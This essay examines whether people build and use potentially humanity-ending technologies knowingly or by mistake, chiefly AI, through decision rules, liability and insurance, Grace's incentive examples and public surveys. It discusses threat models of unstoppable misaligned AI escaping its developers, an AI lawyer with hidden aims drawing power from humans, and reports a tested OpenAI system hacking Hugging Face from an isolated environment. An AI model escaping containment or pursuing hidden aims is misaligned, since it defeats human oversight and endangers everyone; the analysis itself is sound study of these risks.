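# Do people knowingly build and use technologies that could end humanity, or do they do it by mistake?

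## The question and the ways a dangerous technology can come into use

An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The exact definition is still open, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several candidates, which differ, for instance, over whether to count a loss of expected value or a loss of potential. Extinction is the clearest case, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) covers only extinction because people can readily agree on what it means. The paper also argues that the danger now comes mainly from human activity. Humanity has survived natural hazards for at least 100 centuries. From that record, Laplace's law of succession, a simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has never yet happened, gives a chance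 of natural extinction in the next century of 1 in 102, or about 1% at most. Biological weapons, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) add to this risk.

Extinction would kill the people who built a technology that could end humanity along with everybody else, so those who go ahead either do not understand the danger or have some reason to continue despite it. Better tests and clearer warnings can stop someone who has underestimated the danger, but they do little for someone who believes the warnings and expects a competitor to go ahead regardless.

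The question reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic. His resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces the text, in which Coxon asks why people at these companies are still building AI if they believe it could kill everyone. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understand the stakes but think that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first.

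Coxon's account of what former colleagues think is weak evidence of what they believe, but one of them, Evan Hubinger, has stated his own views. He leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system act in accordance with human values. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and as saying that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest people. He also wrote that he thinks the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves.

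By late November, people inside the companies had moved on to arguing about particular systems. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, reports that some of these sources wanted training to stop and others thought the problems could be fixed. Both companies replied that safety concerns could slow their releases.

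Other experts see no such danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and that centralized control of AI is the bigger danger (TVW, *The AI Regulation Debate*, 2026). If he is right, developers who go ahead without fearing extinction are not mistaken.

### Four cases

Someone might use a technology that could end humanity because they want humanity destroyed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) attributes that motive to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Such groups are rare, and their behaviour is easy to explain.

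Three cases remain. In knowing acceptance, people believe the technology carries a serious risk but go ahead for some benefit. In mistaken belief, they go ahead because they think it carries no risk, or much less than it does. A technology can also come into use without anyone deciding to release it, through a leak, a theft or an escape, or when the work of several groups combines to create a danger. In a small example from July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had chosen that outcome.

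Critch and Krueger divide the AI cases more finely. They call an AI technology prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and people could not stop it even if they all agreed to try. They call prepotent AI misaligned if humanity could not survive it. They then ask a series of questions about the developers in a fixed order, and the first "yes" determines the type.

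| Type in Critch and Krueger | What happened | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | No single team was mainly responsible for the system | Release that nobody decided on |
| Unrecognized prepotence | The team failed to see that the system was, or would become, unstoppable | Mistaken belief |
| Unrecognized misalignment | The team saw the system's power but wrongly expected people to survive it | Mistaken belief |
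| Involuntary deployment | The team saw the danger, and the system got out against its wishes | Release that nobody decided on |
| Voluntary deployment | The team saw the danger and permitted deployment | Knowing acceptance, or the wish to destroy |

The line between knowing and mistaken use is not always clear, because individuals can knowingly accept an outcome that the groups involved never collectively chose. In Critch and Krueger's example of uncoordinated development, one group runs a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning work but lacks a key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm, and the system learns of it and gains the missing ability. Neither group produced this result alone, but some members of each might have foreseen it and kept working because their own incentives favoured doing so, much as countries go on emitting carbon.

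Involuntary deployment can also involve a deliberate choice. Critch and Krueger imagine well-meaning developers who suspect that their system is unstoppable and deadly, and who keep it under guard to study it. Then someone makes a careless mistake, hackers steal the code, or the system escapes on its own. Although the release is accidental, the developers chose to build and keep the system, and that decision already carried the risk of an escape. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point to Axios in November 2026, saying that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

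People voluntarily deploy a dangerous technology for different reasons. Some are indifferent to human survival and pursue an aim that has extinction as a side effect. Others are persuaded by a confused moral argument. Still others, such as an army or terrorist group, hope to control the technology and threaten their enemies with it. They intend harm but not extinction, and they mistakenly believe they can keep control.

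A larger difficulty is that the questions allow only yes-or-no answers. Suppose that a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is misaligned, deploys it, and the worst happens. In one sense the team failed to recognize the misalignment, because it expected survival, but it also knew that it was taking a risk. Hubinger's stated belief would put Anthropic in roughly this position if the company deployed a superintelligence without a better plan. In a later scheme, *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) come closer to covering such cases. They ask whether the creators expect the technology to pose a substantial risk to society, and they use the label "willful indifference" where creators allow widespread harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. Even so, a 10% risk and a 0.1% risk call for different decisions, and distinguishing them requires a rule that includes probabilities.

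### A rule for going ahead

An actor, whether a person, a company or a government, goes ahead when

b > q × v

Here b is the private benefit, and v is the loss the actor assigns to a catastrophe, including their own life, the lives of people they care about and whatever weight they give to strangers and later generations. The added risk, q, is how much the actor believes this one choice raises the total probability of catastrophe, given what others will do anyway. The rule treats v as finite, so a large enough benefit would make the actor accept some small chance of disaster.

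A society deciding whether to allow the technology at all should make a different comparison and go ahead only when

B > p × V

where B is the benefit to everyone, p the true risk from the technology's use by all parties together, and V the loss to everyone.

The two rules can lead to different decisions because b and v cover only what one actor cares about. An externality is a harm that someone's action does to other people and that the person therefore leaves out of their own calculation. For any one builder, nearly all the harm of extinction is an externality. Benefits can also go to other people, so a company that keeps only a small part of the value of a new medicine may hold back where society would want it to proceed.

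They also differ because q includes only what the actor adds, not the total. A builder who expects others to deploy the same technology next month may reasonably think that abstaining would change little. Also, q is only a belief, and perhaps nobody knows the true value of p.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these gaps matter. If v is 100 and the private benefit is 2, or 2% of what the actor would give to avoid catastrophe, the actor will go ahead whenever it believes the added risk is below 2%. If the true risk is 10% and nobody else can build the technology, an actor who knows this compares a benefit of 2 with an expected loss of 10 and stops.

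If the same actor instead believes that the risk is 1%, the expected loss seems to be 1, the benefit is still 2, and the actor goes ahead by mistake. An accurate measurement of the danger would have prevented the mistake.

In another version of the story, the actor correctly believes that the risk is 10%, but rivals will deploy anyway, and their systems alone bring the risk to 9%, so the actor's own system adds 1%. The actor again compares 2 with 1 and goes ahead, this time knowingly. A better measurement of the danger would not change the decision.

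A different belief about its rivals would change the actor's decision. If it believed that some of them would also hold back once it did, reducing the total risk from 10% to 5%, it would conclude that building adds 5% to the risk, and it would stop. A builder can therefore judge the technology correctly but still misjudge the competition. Coxon's disagreement with his former colleagues seems to be partly about the competition. He shares their fear of the technology, but he thinks agreements between American companies on the pace of development have become more feasible, although he doubts the world is on track to prevent a global race.

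Going ahead can be the right choice for society. A true risk of 10% is far too high if B is also only 2% of V, but it would pass the test if B were 15% of V. When nobody decides to release a system, the rule applies to the earlier choice to build it or to keep it in a laboratory, and q includes the chance that it gets out.

Because q is a belief, it matters a great deal how well calibrated such beliefs are. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. A single catastrophe could not show whether anyone was calibrated, and extinction would leave nobody to check, so the evidence has to come from forecasts about other things.

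Current estimates of the risk from AI disagree. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* lists several from people who work on AI safety. Adam Gleave, who heads the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over the next several decades. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a more than 50% chance of extinction within one decade. Gleave's longer period includes Soares's decade, so at least one of these estimates is badly wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was vaguer when he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers that Critch and Krueger quote, the median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

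Most of this disagreement would not matter for the invented actor above. A sole builder who accepts at most a 2% risk should stop whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Only the disagreement with people who think the danger negligible would affect the decision. If there are rivals, even that disagreement may matter less, because the total risk can be high while one builder adds little to it.

These calculations differ for three groups of people. Developers build the technology or decide to release it. Users are the customers, companies or armies that put it to work. Bystanders bear the risk but have no say in either decision. One party can belong to more than one group. For example, a government may pay for a weapon and also deploy it, and every developer is a bystander to what its rivals build.

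There are five main views on how people's weighing of the risks and benefits turns out in practice. The first is that nobody who sees the danger will take it on, because their own life is at stake too. Katja Grace argues against this in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), since private gain and the expectation that others will proceed anyway can outweigh a danger that everyone shares. A third view is that some risk of extinction is justified if the benefits to humanity are large enough. A fourth, more hopeful view is that economic growth makes societies safer over time, because richer people have more to lose and more to spend on protection. The fifth is that catastrophe would come through honest error, because the danger stayed hidden until the technology was already in use.

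## The view that self-interest keeps people from building it

Yann LeCun expressed this view at a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, while he was still at Meta, saying "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he also said any AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

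The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He imagined a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamper-proof, and advised against building one. He also considered an AI that kills people by accident because it follows a badly chosen goal too literally. He argued that this could happen only if engineers were brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

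LeCun prefers to compare AI with aircraft. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, from the same year as his Paris remarks, he said it would have been stupid in 1960 to build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and send it across the ocean without a test flight. In an earlier statement, quoted on Muehlhauser's website, LeCun compared the feared disaster to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to switch it off.

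Both men expect builders to discard unsafe designs and keep working on AI until they have safe ones. LeCun told TIME that he would have engineers hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails.

### The steps of the argument

The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Builders share the fate of everyone else, so they have their own reasons to avoid extinction.
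2. Builders can tell a dangerous design from a safe one before it does irreversible harm.
3. Customers, insurers, courts and regulators punish unsafe products, which restrains even a builder who cares little about strangers.
4. Therefore the dangerous version stays unbuilt.

The claims about shared fate, outside punishment and the ability to recognize a dangerous design each concern a different part of the rule that an actor goes ahead when b > q × v, where b is the private benefit, q is the added risk the actor believes there is, and v is the loss from a catastrophe. The first two are about incentives. Shared fate makes v very large, and punishment lowers b because lawsuits and lost customers reduce profits. The third is about knowledge, which keeps q close to the true added risk.

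The prospect of dying along with everyone else restrains builders less than it might seem to. For a purely selfish person, extinction is no worse than any other early death, and people regularly accept small risks of death for money or pleasure. LeCun's "you" also refers to a single builder whose decision settles whether the machine exists, which leaves out rivals who might build it anyway.

Some critics of the AI companies have used the argument in reverse, inferring what builders believe from what they do. In May 2023 a group of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied that if the executives really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their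 data centres at once. The three concluded that most signatories must think the danger is still a long way off.

Evan Hubinger's views partly fit this conclusion, since he fears a future superintelligence rather than present models. Someone who thinks this way can keep building without contradicting themselves if they expect to stop once the danger gets close, but they would have to recognize when that happens.

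LeCun and Pinker are confident that engineers would recognize a technology that could end humanity, and both rely on the record of older technologies. Pinker writes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics and changing rules and designs in response. LeCun similarly says that airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become safe. TIME's editors added a note to his answer saying that thousands of passengers had died during this trial and error.

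The record therefore supports this view less than it seems to. Engineers made aircraft safe by examining crashes, but no one would be left to examine an accident that killed everyone. The same method could prevent such an accident only if smaller failures came first and were similar enough to teach people how to avoid it. Pinker expects AI to develop gradually in this way, with tests before each use. He was confident partly because AI's abilities were narrow in 2019. They no longer are, but gradual testing could still work with more capable systems. Testing can also be dangerous, as when an OpenAI system that was still being tested hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

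### Liability, insurance and reputation

LeCun relies on regulation as well as builders' good sense. In an interview reported by Gizmodo, he said that most companies simply maximize profits, that rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire, and that the same will be true of AI.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines how well such pressures work, using the most advanced AI companies as the test case. Trout has an interest in the answer as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI products, although the company did not pay for the research.

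The process starts with liability. If courts make a company pay for the harm it causes, the company adds precautions until another dollar spent on safety would save less than a dollar in expected damages. If companies are well informed and courts work properly, this produces the level of care that is best for society.

Insurance turns the uncertain future loss into a regular bill that the company pays now. This matters because managers often stay in a post for only a few years, and a rare disaster will probably happen after they leave. The insurer estimates the risk, charges careless companies more, inspects their work and can refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage. Insurance makes an industry safer only when the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect, which economists call moral hazard.

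Reputation adds to both pressures, since customers who hear about accidents can buy from someone else. All three work well against frequent accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because the customers notice the problem and insurers have enough past claims to set a fair price. Trout gives the example of chatbots that state invented facts. A company that solved this problem would win business from its rivals, so AI companies work on it without anyone forcing them to. Car insurers also jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

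Rare disasters that hurt strangers are harder to prevent this way. The victims are not customers who can take their business elsewhere, so it is mainly the threat of liability that must make a company careful. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and lawyers call it judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Trout cites strong evidence from cases of environmental damage that being judgment-proof makes companies less careful.

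For example, suppose a safety measure costs $300 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the accident would do $50 billion of damage, the measure prevents $500 million of expected damage, which is more than it costs. A company worth $100 billion would buy it, since it would have to pay for all the damage. A company worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, so the measure reduces its owners' expected loss by only $200 million. That is less than the measure costs, so they wouldn't buy it.

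Owners also lose a company's future profits if it goes bankrupt, so its worth should include them. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model Trout describes, find that the prospect of losing these profits can make companies very careful if an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy. If poor profits are the more likely cause, companies spend too little on safety. Trout thinks many AI start-ups worry more about falling behind their competitors than about being sued.

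After extinction nobody would be left to sue, so the expected damages would be zero. No insurer would charge for the risk either, because it would never have to pay a claim. A builder's only self-interested reason to prevent extinction is the wish to live, whereas liability, insurance costs and reputation also discourage ordinary accidents.

The economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, even by combining several policies. Existing policies also exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

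Trout was surprised to find that inability to pay is not the main weakness for the biggest companies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt them, though it could bankrupt many start-ups. But $20 billion is the most insurers can cover, and a disaster could cost far more. A loss of several trillion dollars would exceed the net assets of any of these companies and the roughly $1.1 trillion that all American property and casualty insurers hold in reserve.

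The other weaknesses Trout identifies also apply to rich companies. Research into preventing rare disasters brings in few customers, and competitors can copy the results. People also tend to treat very small probabilities as if they were zero. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This claim appeals to intuition, but it is hard to see why a cash reserve would restrain someone who was not restrained by the prospect of their own death.

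Reputation can make competitors police each other. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. Plant operators then created an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a jointly owned insurer that covers only the institute's members. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, though it also depended on the government's power to revoke licences. The operators already had insurance against harm to third parties before the accident, but they set up this system only afterwards.

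Governments could strengthen these pressures. Trout proposes making AI companies buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from one specialized insurer they own together. Measures against large but survivable disasters should also reduce the risk of extinction where the causes are similar. For disasters that no private insurer can cover, the government could charge premiums itself. A premium for the risk of extinction would never pay for a claim, so it would work as a tax on the risk. But officials would need to know how large the risk is to set the tax, and experts disagree widely about that.

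The economist Joshua Gans also defends relying on penalties after the event. He models research on two competing technologies and finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in most scenarios. But the best policy in his model depends heavily on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits, and extinction is the largest possible harm.

### Technologies that people gave up

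History is a more direct test of this view, because people have sometimes turned down technologies that promised large gains. One response to the fear that someone will build a machine that annihilates humanity is to build a safer machine first. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people should at least consider trying to prevent such machines from being built at all while it is unclear how dangerous they would be. She claims only that restraint is realistic, whereas LeCun expects builders to choose it.

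AI Impacts, which published the essay, has also collected historical examples. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* includes only cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. For each case, the researchers record how much value the actor gave up and what caused the restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last edited in October 2023, lists three cases the researchers had investigated and 11 more they considered plausible.

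The first case investigated is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. AI Impacts estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists and environmental groups have opposed the experiments needed before any large-scale use.

Some countries have also turned away from nuclear power, losing an estimated $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents served as warnings. AI Impacts' examples include the cancellation of the Bodega Bay plant in the United States in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors.

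The last investigated case is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that not running such trials during the COVID-19 pandemic cost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths. It blames the incentives of the ethics boards that review medical research. A board can expect blame if a volunteer dies, but little credit for the lives a faster vaccine would save.

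The forgone gains were large in all three cases, although the estimates are rough and each range spans a factor of ten. But much of the benefit would have gone to the public, so the companies and governments that held back had less to gain than these totals. A drug company, for example, would have received only a fraction of the value of ending a pandemic sooner.

The reasons for restraint also differed. Fear of accidents played a large part in the opposition to nuclear power, while research ethics and the rules that enforce it held back challenge trials. AI Impacts does not report that fear for their own lives stopped the would-be builders in any of these cases. The study was unlikely to include such cases, because it selected for harms that fall on other people. It therefore cannot confirm that shared fate restrains builders, but it gives evidence that moral objections, public opposition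 and regulation can overcome large incentives, at least for a time.

Human reproductive cloning is a popular example of restraint, but it is not on the list. The nearest entry is the genetic engineering of humans, which AI Impacts had not investigated, so the list doesn't show whether danger, disgust, law or weak demand held people back. Cases in which the researchers could have been among the victims would be better tests of shared fate. Examples include the gene-splicing experiments discussed at the Asilomar conference in 1975, work towards mirror bacteria, and the AI training that companies paused in 2026.

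Restraint may also be harder with AI than with nuclear power. A reader of the essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* commented that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. With profits expected so soon, politicians would find it harder to win support for strict rules.

AI Impacts collected only cases of restraint, so its list also can't be used to estimate how often people resist such temptations. In several of these cases, only some countries held back. Germany closed its reactors while other countries kept theirs running, and nuclear weapons are on the list because some governments declined to build them. If a technology could kill everyone, a single government or company that went ahead with it would put everyone at risk.

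## The view that private gain outweighs a danger shared by everyone

Writing for AI Impacts in 2022, Katja Grace argued that many people would deploy an AI system even if they knew it might end humanity and badly wanted humanity to survive. Her reasons are that nearly all the harm would fall on other people, and that one person who holds back prevents little of it if others will go ahead anyway.

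This argument doesn't assume that anyone is reckless or mistaken, but it depends on three conditions. The system must benefit the person who uses it. The catastrophe must be uncertain or far off, so that the person can expect to enjoy the benefit. The person must not value humanity's survival enormously more than everything else in their life.

Grace expects private gain to commonly outweigh the shared danger if advanced AI is dangerous. In many scenarios, the disaster comes decades after the decisions that caused it. People also care less about strangers in the future than about themselves today, and she points out that they rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. Many say they don't care about humanity's long-run existence for its own sake. A dangerous system may also benefit its owner for years. An AI that mines coal aggressively could make a mining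 company rich, and only later gain enough resources and control to keep mining until it did terrible damage.

The argument that the danger is decades away looks weaker than it did in 2022. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next ten years, so a developer who agrees with him can't count on having a long career before any catastrophe.

### A developer who could lose a career

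One of Grace's examples is a developer who can either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. The developer believes that models will threaten humanity's existence at some unknown size, and sees a 1% chance that this model is that large. Calling off the project would badly damage the developer's career. Grace supposes that the developer values the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as that career.

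Suppose that a developer who stops would lose their whole career, and that deploying carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The developer should then stop only if they value humanity's future at more than 100 careers. If they value it at 10, the expected loss from deploying is a tenth of a career, so they deploy. Grace therefore assumes more than she needs to, because someone who valued humanity's future at 50 careers would also deploy. If stopping meant losing only a fifth of the career, the threshold would fall to 20 careers.

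The break-even value is 1 divided by the added risk, so it drops quickly as the risk rises:

| Added risk from deploying | Value of avoiding catastrophe at which the developer stops |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 100 careers |
| 5% | More than 20 careers |
| 10% | More than 10 careers |
| 25% | More than 4 careers |
| 50% | More than 2 careers |

This partly supports the view that self-interest restrains people. A developer who values their own life and the lives of their two children at three careers each, or nine in total, will stop once the added risk passes about 11%, even if they care about nobody else. Most parents would probably refuse a 50% risk without thinking about the rest of humanity. At a 1% risk, though, concern for themselves and their children won't be enough to stop the developer unless they value those lives at more than 100 careers in total.

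Some company heads have given estimates of the risk from AI that are high enough for the danger to their own lives to matter. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% in interviews, and that their businesses kept developing AI. But these figures are for the total risk, not the risk that one company adds. An executive who believes in a total risk of 25%, of which their own company adds 1%, belongs in the first row of the table, not the fourth.

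Ordinary researchers give lower figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Since the question covered all future AI, a researcher who gave the median answer would assign much less than 5% to any one model, and fear for their own life would then be a weak reason to give up a career.

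The developer in Grace's example makes only one decision, but a career in AI might involve twenty models. If each has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, given that the earlier ones were harmless, the chance of catastrophe over the whole career is about 18%. Someone who values humanity's future ten times as much as their career should count that risk as a loss of 1.8 careers, and so should turn the career down. Yet if they weigh the career against the risk from one model at a time, they will go ahead every time. They mistakenly count the full value of the career against each small risk, when it can be counted only once. Grace's example therefore works best for a developer who is near the end of a project or career, or who does not look ahead.

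### A user who wants a cheap lawyer

Developers build these systems because they expect people to pay for them. In Grace's other example, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The person believes that the AI lawyer has bad aims, and that humanity is gradually losing power as money and resources move to such systems. They care about this, but their own purchase would add only a little to the problem, so they choose the AI.

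Cheap AI legal help already exists, though today's tools may not have the hidden aims that Grace imagines. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, write that people can get legal advice, or something that resembles it, at any time and at minimal cost. The European Union's AI Act classes tools that judges use to administer justice as high-risk and requires testing before they go on sale, but it does not do the same for tools that citizens use to ask about the law.

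The user's own reasons for restraint are weak, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that 100 million such purchases together raise the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, so that each adds one in a billion. If a user values their own survival at $10 million, the risk from one purchase costs them one cent, while the saving is $9,900. Including the user's children would raise the cost to a few cents.

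One customer usually doesn't change a company's plans, but occasionally one does, so the user's expected effect on the risk is not zero. Suppose a developer trains another large model each time it gains a million customers, and each such model adds 0.1% to the risk. Each customer then has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a new model. Multiplying that chance by 0.1% again gives an expected added risk of one in a billion.

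A one-in-a-billion risk is almost nothing to the user, but it falls on about eight billion people, which makes eight expected deaths. A person who would pay $9,900 to save eight strangers should therefore hire the human lawyer. This result depends on how many purchases it takes to add the same 10%. If it took ten billion, each would cause 0.08 expected deaths, and hiring the human would cost about $124,000 for each life saved. Few people give that much to strangers. So the user can be right that one purchase adds almost nothing to the probability of extinction, and still do a great deal of expected harm. Hardly anyone thinks about a purchase in this way, and whether those who do will buy depends on how much they would pay to protect people they don't know.

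The same user would gain from a ban that applied to everyone. The ban would cost them $9,900 but remove a 10% risk of death, which is worth $1 million to them if they value their life at $10 million. They could therefore buy the AI lawyer and also vote to ban it without contradicting themselves.

### Students who would pay for everyone to quit

Economists have found people in a similar position among social media users. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment conducted in the summer of 2023 with American college students, whose average age was 21. The main samples were 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users, and a separate group of 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users.

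The researchers asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept using theirs. They then asked the same question when all participating students at the university had also received an offer to quit. Finally, they asked each user to value a shutdown of every participating student's account, including their own. Users could either ask for money to accept this shutdown or offer to pay for it.

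| Situation, for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Quits while others stay | Needs to receive $55 | Needs to receive $47 |
| Quits after others have received an offer to quit | Needs to receive $39 | Needs to receive $37 |
| All participating students quit | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that a computer would pick an amount at random. If a chosen student had agreed to quit for less than that amount, the student would quit and receive the amount the computer picked. Asking for more could not raise the payment, but it could lose the student a deal they wanted.

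The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. In the researchers' model, the $79 difference is the cost of being left out while others keep using the app. When the researchers directly asked students who did not use TikTok, they found that these students would have paid a similar amount, $65 on average, to have the users quit.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, meaning that people choose to use a product although they would be better off if nobody did. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for a shared shutdown. The two apps differ in a way the averages don't show, because the median Instagram user would still have needed to be paid $10 to accept one.

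*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the same experiment was run with map apps, only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without them, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. The students were therefore not simply against phones or technology companies. Among users who wanted a shared shutdown, 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

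The experiment has some weaknesses. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused seem to like the product more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused preferred a world without Instagram, against 57% of those who agreed. The shared shutdown also never happened. It required two-thirds of the students at a university, but the recruiting company had signed up about 7% on average. The researchers admit that their instructions came close to deception. Disbelief doesn't explain the result, however, because participants gave the Instagram shutdown about a 45% chance of going ahead, and those who thought it more likely valued the app even less.

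It is harder to say how much the students have in common with people who use AI. The students knew the harm of social media from their own lives, and they could end some of it by quitting. Nobody has experienced human extinction, and one person who quits AI remains exposed to the same danger. The students also disliked a product that wasted their time or made them anxious, so the experiment can't show that people would use one they believed could kill them. Still, it shows that heavy use of a product is poor evidence that its users are glad it exists.

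AI can also put pressure on people who don't use it to start. Kieslich and colleagues give the example of a legal dispute in which one side consults an AI and the other has to respond. The other side may have to use AI too to avoid losing, much as students stay on Instagram because their friends are there.

### What people fear and what they use

Grace's user knows about the danger, so the example describes real users only if they believe AI could end humanity. In October 2025, Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. A quarter said yes, up from 20% in 2023. In the same survey, 61% said AI creates more problems than it solves for them personally.

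Americans also seem worried. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, two-thirds of adults worried that advanced AI would probably cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. *My hobby running deranged surveys* reports informal online polls in which 6% of Americans thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one. Support doubled to 12% when the question was about AI that improves itself, although many researchers see self-improvement as the most likely route to superintelligence. People may not have firm views on questions they have rarely considered.

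People can also fear AI and still have a reason to use it, because they hope it will do good. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 60% of respondents in an October 2025 poll thought AI was at least somewhat likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change.

Kieslich and colleagues write that generative AI, which produces text and images on request, has spread to every part of society, and they cite surveys in which many lawyers already use AI or plan to. They also cite research in which people who see more risk in AI are more hesitant to adopt it. An older YouGov poll appears to conflict with that research. In the poll, 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, a higher share than among people who never used them.

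The two findings are compatible if some fears discourage people from using AI more than others do. A person can avoid leaking private information to a chatbot by not using it, but not using it gives them almost no protection against extinction. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians that supports this explanation. When asked what stops people from using AI, 57% named privacy and 32% named distrust of the companies that make it.

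Another explanation is that fear of extinction rarely leads people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and find nothing in the warnings that connects with their own lives. If they are right, many users have heard of the danger and put it out of their minds, rather than weighing it and accepting it. That is closer to mistaken belief than to Grace's example.

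Half of the respondents to Noetel's survey refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending human lifespans by 20 years. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay. Catastrophe is a broader term than extinction, so people might refuse even smaller risks if they were told that everyone would die. But the respondents gave up nothing by answering, and Noetel himself argues for stricter rules.

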